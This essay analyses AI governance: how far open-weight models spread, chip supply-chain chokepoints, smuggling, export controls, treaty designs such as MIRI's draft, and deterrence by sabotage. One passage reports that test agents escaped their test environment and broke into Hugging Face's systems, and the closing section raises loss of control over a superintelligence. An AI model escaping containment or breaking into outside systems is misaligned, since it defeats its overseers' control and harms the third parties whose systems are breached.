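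An agreement not to use a published model would have to bind everyone who has downloaded it, and nobody knows how many people that is, partly because they can use the model without dealing with its developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, so an official looking for payments to Chinese AI companies would have missed both.

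Visible traffic suggests that open models are very widely used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. This is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

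Hosting companies like Fireworks are far fewer than their customers, so governments could require them to check who uses a dangerous model and for what. This would restore some of the oversight that publishing a model's weights removes, but it would miss anyone who runs the model on their own server, which gives a careful attacker a good reason to buy one.

Restraint on release needs fewer parties, but it leaves less room for failure. Suppose ten developers agree not to publish models above a certain level, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will break it that year, and a single breach gives the model to everyone. The risk is higher if developers sincerely disagree about the danger, because the most optimistic one decides for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Özcan and colleagues similarly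 observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Raschka's figures roughly show what partial restraint would achieve. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights and everyone else kept the same distance from the frontier, the delay would grow from about three months to at most six. The extra three months might help defenders, but the capability would still become public.

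### Why developers give their models away

A limit on release is easier to keep if publishers have little to lose from it, so their motives matter. Luong describes the Chinese approach as a feedback loop in which cheap, downloadable models attract users worldwide, who adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more users. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes a deliberate, state-supported strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It adds that the developers have begun to make money from this dependence.

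These explanations are compatible, since a company can give away a product to win customers while its government supports the giveaway for other reasons. But they suggest different ways publication could end. A developer with commercial motives may stop on its own when paid access becomes more profitable. If the Chinese government is behind the strategy, it could order a halt, but it would probably want something in return.

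Companies' commercial motives for releasing weights can change. Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights until 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's service. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but has withheld those of some of the larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max.

Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to depend less on foreign AI, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that Mistral's latest large release was in October. Governments that also want to depend less on foreign AI might resist limits on publishing model weights even if they worried about misuse, because closed American models would be the obvious replacement.

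Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon probably also expects to profit indirectly. The Centre for Future Generations lists demand for a developer's other products as a common reason for publishing weights, and Amazon rents out the computers on which many customers would run Ergo. A company that rents out computers loses less from a limit on publishing weights than one whose whole business depends on its models being free, since customers would need computers for closed models too.

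### What China and the United States did in 2026

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

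The exemption makes sense because no export control could recall a model that people abroad already have. The licensing rule may matter more for restraint. If a developer needs a licence before publishing a new model, officials can refuse it, however simple the procedure. China's government could then restrain four of the six main publishers without foreign governments having to deal with them. It has shown little sign of planning to use the rule this way. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, though it named preventing misuse as one of its aims.

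American policy has focused more on who publishes the models than on how many people can run them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a 20 November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, written after briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telephone network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the government to find out where organisations are using them.

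The House report's main remedy is to build American models that companies can download and adapt. This would reduce dependence on China but not the number of actors who can run advanced AI. Publishing American models that are better than the Chinese ones would shorten the delay before a new capability reached everyone. The report treats publication by a rival as the problem, but an agreement on AI restraint would have to address publication of a dangerous model by anyone.

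The report also shows how hard it would be to stop people using a model after its release. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. DoorDash was cooperating with the investigation, but someone who wanted to keep using a banned model could do so simply by not disclosing it.

The US government has so far not restricted the publication of open weights. Mozilla reports that it considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking some frontier models for cyber risks, but it reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models, which nobody can withdraw, therefore receive less scrutiny than models their developers could switch off. According to Semafor's *Open-weight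 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models may carry a higher risk, but that governments should test all powerful models.

### The case for openness

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and Axios reports that the company offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. A programme like Project Glasswing, by contrast, reaches only the defenders that one company selects.

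Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports his point, because users were still exposed after the developers had repaired the flaws. But this supports delaying publication until defenders have acted more than it supports a permanent ban. Z.ai accepted the principle of delay when it held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, although a hospital needs far longer.

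Openness also makes power less concentrated. If only three or four companies controlled all the advanced models, they and their governments could decide who could use them. The provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it, but nobody can take away a downloaded copy. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses diseased cassava plants and works offline on a farmer's phone. Neither use needs a model near the frontier, so a limit that covered only the most dangerous capabilities would not affect them.

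The concern about power also affects enforcement, because a state without its own frontier developer might refuse to support a limit that left it dependent on American or Chinese companies. Allowing publication below the limit would give that state something in return for its cooperation, much as the ozone fund did for China and India.

Published weights also let outsiders examine a model. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Under an agreement on restraint, inspectors from any country could test a published model, but not a secret one, to see whether it exceeded the limit. The test would come too late to stop the model from spreading, but it could show which developer had broken the agreement and how.

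Inspecting weights has limits. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the models or check everything that shaped them. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and the same could be true of models from other countries.

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers may publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough. This would preserve most of the benefits of open weights, because most open models are far from dangerous. But it would require common tests and someone with the authority to refuse publication, and in 2025 they found no widely adopted standard for making the decision. If one country declined to apply the tests, developers could publish everything there.

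### Whether scarce hardware keeps the numbers down

Large models need expensive chips to run, so some people doubt that open weights spread advanced AI very far. At the prices given earlier for training hardware, a server that could run one copy of Mistral's Large 4 costs roughly $190,000 to $380,000. The model has about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each is compressed to half a byte, a common practice that sacrifices a little quality, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold them and have some room left for the calculations.

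This is too much for most individuals but not for a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 of the same chips, more than 3,600 times as many.

Smaller models cost less to run, but someone limited to one chip gives up much more performance than someone with a server. Mozilla's figures from September 2026 put the best open model that fits on one server ten points below the overall leader on an index of AI performance, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a model running on a gaming chip could match the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. Mozilla's figures are not in months, so they don't show whether that delay has changed.

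Most users do not need to buy hardware, because they can rent it by the task. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt to attack its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in its comparison. At that rate, $1 million would pay for almost 22,000 attempts with GLM-5.2.

Hardware is still an obstacle for ordinary users. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common major challenge was the cost of computing and infrastructure, named by 27%. In August 2026, DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for the text its models produce. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model, and it may reflect a shortage of chips. But the long-term trend is downwards, with the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 falling about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold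 a year.

This gives more protection against harms that require running many copies of a model. A state that wanted to automate AI research with a published model might need to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Its supply of chips would then limit it more than its access to the weights, and China, with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, would be at a disadvantage to the United States. Attacking thousands of companies at once would also take a lot of hardware, though probably less than a large hosting company already has. Fireworks, for example, handles as many tokens each day as 400,000 of AISI's long attempts.

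Scarce chips offer little protection against a harm that needs only one success. Each Firefox exploit cost about $1,000, and someone planning a biological attack might need a model's advice for only a few weeks. These users could share a rented server with thousands of harmless customers, and they would use too few chips for anyone to notice.

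## Chip supply as a point of control over many developers

Governments might be able to police AI as they policed CFCs, by watching a few producers instead of millions of users. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Chip supply is a point of control because watching the suppliers constrains every developer that needs the chips, including developers inspectors don't know about.

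### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmaking begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. The densest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A factory then builds up the circuits and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the logic dies, which do the calculating, for the leading AI chips.

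The logic dies need a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Packaging then connects the memory to the logic dies through thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory, as Epoch AI explains. TSMC also does most of this packaging. Finally, server companies build the chips into computers for data centres.

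| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML |
| The most advanced logic dies | One dominates: TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three outside China: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | One dominates: TSMC |
| Chip design | One leader, Nvidia, and a few others, including Google with its partner Broadcom |
| Ownership of finished chips | Many, but five hold most of the computing power |

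The five large owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chain have only one to three companies. Those companies are also in friendly places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

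An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose a banned buyer needs five products to build its own chip industry, and each manufacturer has an independent 20% chance of selling to it.

| Manufacturers of each product | Chance that the buyer obtains all five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 57% |

With few suppliers, the buyer's task is hard because it needs a willing seller at every step.

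This protection applies only to making chips. A buyer who obtains finished chips skips all five steps, and many more parties handle finished chips than carry out those steps. In mid-2024, one newspaper found roughly 70 sellers of restricted chips in China, and another found roughly 100.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes the Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty based on this concentration and modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check that states enforced them on their companies. States that complied could import advanced chips, and members would refuse to export large quantities of them to any other state until it complied.

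Members would gain a secure supply of chips and some assurance that nobody was training dangerous models without oversight. They would also avoid being undercut by a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers by not regulating them. An outsider would keep the chips it already had, but Belfield expects these to fall behind within months or years as better ones appear.

The agreement would work like the closed clubs Barrett describes, since members could withhold the benefit from a violator without breaking the limit themselves. Only the few states that supply chips would have to take an active part.

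Belfield suggests introducing the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
2. A chain of custody shows who is responsible for each chip, and inspectors carry out random audits.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would estimate a chip's location from how long it took to answer a signal. Others would limit how many chips can work together, or prevent a large training run from starting until several parties approved it.
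4. Members withhold chips from states that do not comply with the safeguards.

The agreement would leave nearly all computing unaffected. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement, like the NPT, could seem to divide the world unfairly, that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent conditions on their supply, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the American export controls of 2024 did not. This offer has become less attractive since December 2025, when the United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China without such safeguards.

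Another objection is that restrictions encourage smuggling. In 2024, Belfield could answer that most assessments found it relatively small, but later evidence suggests otherwise.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that buyers in China still obtained smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

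Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the total, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

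The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the evidence does not narrow that range much. Other estimates provide only limited support because they share some assumptions with Epoch AI's. For example, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its own.

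Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but this gap is large and consistent with the other evidence.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) later gave a higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At the earlier figure of 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, this would be about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. That number would be higher if many of the chips were newer and more efficient.

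Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal shipments of semiconductor technology to China. The largest was a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. But the total is small compared with the trade, since prosecutors allege that a single scheme involving employees of the server company Supermicro diverted chips worth $2.5 billion.

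The controls still make chips more expensive. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the cost of training to a given capability falls fourfold a year, doubling that cost delays a buyer by only six months. The limit on quantity probably matters more, since a developer may be unable to find 100,000 smuggled chips at any price.

### Renting chips abroad

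Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which the American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. By comparison, he thinks only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences.

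Even Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, had trouble establishing where one customer's chips were. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the imported chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

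Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China, and its chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the substitutes, but Nvidia has nothing comparable to gain from export controls. Nvidia loses less from the controls while other customers are waiting for chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply.

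*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to supply foreign data centres that provide significant compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The bureau warns that it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to police their own companies.

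According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule treats compute as significant above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At the rate used earlier for training runs, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect will not be clear before 2027.

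### China's own chips

With a successful domestic chip industry, Chinese developers would no longer need to smuggle or rent chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, is still far from making this possible. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would be equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

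The controls on manufacturing equipment appear to explain much of this. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce such machines before 2030.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Much of Huawei's earlier production relied on foreign parts, including logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in usable HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would still be less powerful.

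Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of finished chips, but China has not managed to replace the few companies that make the advanced equipment and components, even though it has strong reasons to try. This is the best evidence for Belfield's argument.

### What less compute does to Chinese developers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips it rents abroad. It compares this with a world total of 20 million.

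Rhodium Group has projected how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. One would let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The other would enforce strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
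| Rental allowed | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in every column, but opponents argue that they also push China to build its own industry sooner. If strict controls made that industry grow fast and permissive controls left it growing slowly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. But China is already trying to become self-reliant, so permissive controls might not slow its industry much.

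A large gap in compute can still mean a short delay. If the leaders use five times as much training compute each year and methods become three times as efficient, their effective compute grows fifteenfold. A developer with one-seventh of their compute and equally good methods is then

ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years

behind, or about nine months. With one-twelfth, the delay is 11 months. Recent frontier runs have grown more slowly than this. If effective compute grew only 7.5-fold a year, the delays would be about 12 and 15 months.

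Chinese open models trail American ones by roughly three to six months on most tests, a smaller gap than this arithmetic suggests. Distillation and the time American companies spend testing models before release may partly explain why the gap is smaller. Scarce compute also limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, so the controls may hold Chinese companies back more than test scores show.

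Suppose the leaders stopped at an agreed level under a restraint agreement, and a developer outside the agreement had one-seventh of their compute. The outsider would reach that level in about nine months if its compute and methods kept improving at the earlier rates. If members stopped its compute from growing, better methods alone would take it there in about 21 months. In this example, chip controls would roughly double the time available for negotiation or defence, but they would not keep the outsider below the limit permanently.

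### New suppliers and Chinese retaliation

More companies are designing AI chips, which makes watching Nvidia alone less effective. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the growth in designers adds little to the number of factories. A control on factories or lithography machines therefore tends to last longer than one on designers.

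China also has suppliers that others depend on. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts China's share of the rare earths needed for semiconductors at about 90%. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers also comes from China. Because there are few suppliers, each side can hurt the other, and a government that fears retaliation may not carry out its threat to withhold chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply, so the United States probably has the stronger position.

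### Chips already sold

The total computing capacity of the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

At that rate, the chips in use when an agreement begins would provide only 38% of the world's capacity after one year and 15% after two. This supports Belfield's view that stockpiles lose their value quickly, but only when their owners are competing with developers who keep buying chips. A limit on AI could slow chip sales, and the old stock would then remain a large share of the total.

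The compute needed for a given capability also stays the same or falls over time, however many new chips others have. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled, enough for 22 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if their owners could bring them together. Future export controls can't remove these chips, although any made with remote controls could in principle stop working when their permission expired.

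More efficient training methods also weaken fixed limits on chip numbers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 100-day training run that needs 29,000 H100s today will need fewer than 760 in a little over three years. A developer could then do the run without reaching the threshold in the new American rule. Lowering the threshold to compensate would affect many more ordinary customers.

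### Training across many sites

The largest data centres are easy to spot, but developers can split training across several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. The size of today's largest multi-site runs is hard to establish because most leading companies no longer disclose their training compute.

Companies are still building much larger single sites. The record for computing power at one site rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is easier when they are close together. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use less than a tenth of the June 2025 site, so a leading developer has little need to split such a run across several sites.

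Splitting a training run among sites makes it harder for inspectors to find, but it does not reduce the number of chips the developer must buy. A registry of chip sales can therefore still work when satellite images and electricity records do not. The American rule accounts for split runs by counting linked data centres together. This requires knowing which sites are linked and who uses them, which is harder when the sites have different owners in different countries.

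Location checks could help. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in using them to detect smuggling. Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia would not reveal who was renting it or what they were training, so enforcers would also need information from data centre operators.

### The actors that chip control reaches

Chip controls most affect developers that want to train frontier models. These developers need tens or hundreds of thousands of recent chips and must keep buying more, so a handful of suppliers can hold them back. Even at the frontier, though, the controls have so far only delayed China.

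Control over the chip supply constrains the leading developers more than those trying to reproduce a capability some years later. Export controls can limit how many chips these later developers buy, but the number they need to reproduce the capability keeps falling. A state with an old data centre may eventually be able to train what only the leaders could train before.

Chip controls would mostly miss people who run or modify published models. A customer could rent enough H100s to run about 95 copies of a trillion-parameter model without crossing the threshold in the American rule. Smaller models run on gaming chips, which Belfield's agreement would exempt by design. Lowering the threshold to catch these users would mean tracking ordinary computers, but the reason for using chips as a point of control was that there were few to watch.

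## Making states answer for their firms, and agreements among a few states

Most frontier developers and most chip suppliers are in a few countries, whose governments have legal powers over them that foreign governments lack. A treaty could use these powers through nested responsibility, in which it binds states and each state polices the firms and people within its borders. If an American company trained a forbidden model, the other members would hold the US government responsible. China's crackdown on illegal CFC-11 followed this pattern.

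*Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies the idea to AI. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would agree on limits on computation, which each member state would then write into law. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out and offer technical help to those that joined.

### Fewer players, but just as many developers

Nesting shrinks the group that has to bargain and punish. For the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, it replaces twelve companies with four governments. But any of the twelve companies could still cause the harm.

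Imagine that the four countries have three companies each. Every company has a 10% chance per year of trying to break the limit, and a government that polices its companies stops 95% of attempts. Each government also has a 1% chance of running a forbidden project itself. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

| Situation | Chance of at least one violation in a year |
|---|---|
| All four governments police their companies | 10% |
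| One government does not | 33% |
| All twelve companies move to the country that does not | 73% |

Nested responsibility therefore needs capable governments, willing governments and few havens.

The United States has struggled to stop chips from being smuggled to China. According to Epoch AI, the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered gave China about a quarter as much compute as it obtained legally or made itself. A state should find it easier to detect a forbidden training run on its own territory than to trace smuggled chips, because a data centre stays in one place and inspectors can enter it, though they would still need to understand what they found there.

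A government may also not want to catch its own companies, especially if it expects them to give it an economic or military lead. *Keep the Future Human* would address part of this problem by having chip owners report their computation to an international agency as well as to their own government. Later, the hardware would report to the agency directly. A government could then no longer quietly alter a company's figures to protect it, though it could still refuse to act on them.

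Havens may become more common. According to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, Silicon Valley is considering moving some of its computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to host it. If an American company had a data centre in the Gulf, Washington could regulate the company, and the host government could inspect the building or cut off its electricity. Unless a treaty made both governments responsible, each could leave enforcement to the other. A small state that earned much of its income from data centres would have a strong reason to do so.

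### Where the compute is

The usual estimate of national shares comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analysed 500 machines. Epoch AI published a newer estimate, based on customs records, in October 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |

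The two rows measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. The United States is far ahead in both. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in conventional supercomputing, now have marginal roles.

China also has few very large sites. It had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the 60 sites account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so inspectors who watched only these sites would miss most of it.

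The number of states that matter depends on where the limit is set. Only the United States, and perhaps China, can compete at the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs far fewer chips, about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 0.15% of a world total of 20 million. The 18% of those chips outside the United States and China could support more than 120 such runs at once. Nobody has published a count of the states that could carry out such a run by taking over every chip on their territory, but there could easily be twenty.

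These shares also reflect where chips are located, not who uses them. Chinese companies rent compute abroad, so a limit that China enforced only within its borders would not cover everything its developers do.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its researchers set out one of the most detailed designs for an agreement among states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

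The MIRI draft sets two thresholds for training compute. The last column uses the earlier figures for an H100's output.

| Training compute | Rule | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Fewer than 3 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 3 to 290 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 290 |

The upper threshold is very low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would ban training another model like it. The MIRI researchers chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. But 290 H100s cost only about $7–14 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. The draft would have to restrain a far larger number of capable actors than a limit at the frontier would.

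Members would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would also track new chips from the factory. Any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of the legal size poses little danger at first. But it would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so some runs that needed approval could escape notice. Better methods are a more serious problem. If they cut the compute required by a factor of three each year, after three years the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten weeks.

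For this reason the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. The MIRI researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Inspectors would interview them, and governments would use intelligence services and whistleblowers to look for secret projects. Each state would therefore have to police these people as well as companies and data centres.

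States outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means, which the researchers do not specify.

### The draft with two, five and twenty capable states

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. The MIRI researchers want as many countries as possible to join but few to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can respond quickly.

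If only the United States and China could break the limit, each would have one rival to watch, but the researchers expect each would still assume the other was hiding chips. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

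With five capable states, the council could admit the other three or police them from outside. Admitting them would give them a reason to cooperate, but it would also add three possible vetoes if the council required unanimity. Policing them from outside would be practical as long as they needed imported chips.

With twenty capable states, the draft agreement would depend less on mutual restraint and more on the leverage of the United States and China over other states. The MIRI researchers believe the two could persuade nearly all states to join through influence, promises of security and access to AI for permitted uses. Nuclear history gives this some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union restrained many of their allies, but North Korea built a bomb even though the United States and China both opposed it.

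The draft's halt might last for decades, which makes a large number of capable states especially risky. If each capable state had a 2% chance per year of completing a secret project, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 33% with two states, 64% with five and 98% with twenty. Because the draft sets a low threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, it probably starts with at least twenty capable states.

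The researchers address the criticism that the plan leaves chips in existence, so a state that broke away could move quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories might make this take a decade or more. They reply that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the treaty should be enough, and that destroying the chips would give up the benefits of existing AI. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for either version, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

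### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that a state would disable any rival project that seemed about to produce a vastly more powerful AI, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Each state expects this response, so none makes the attempt. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

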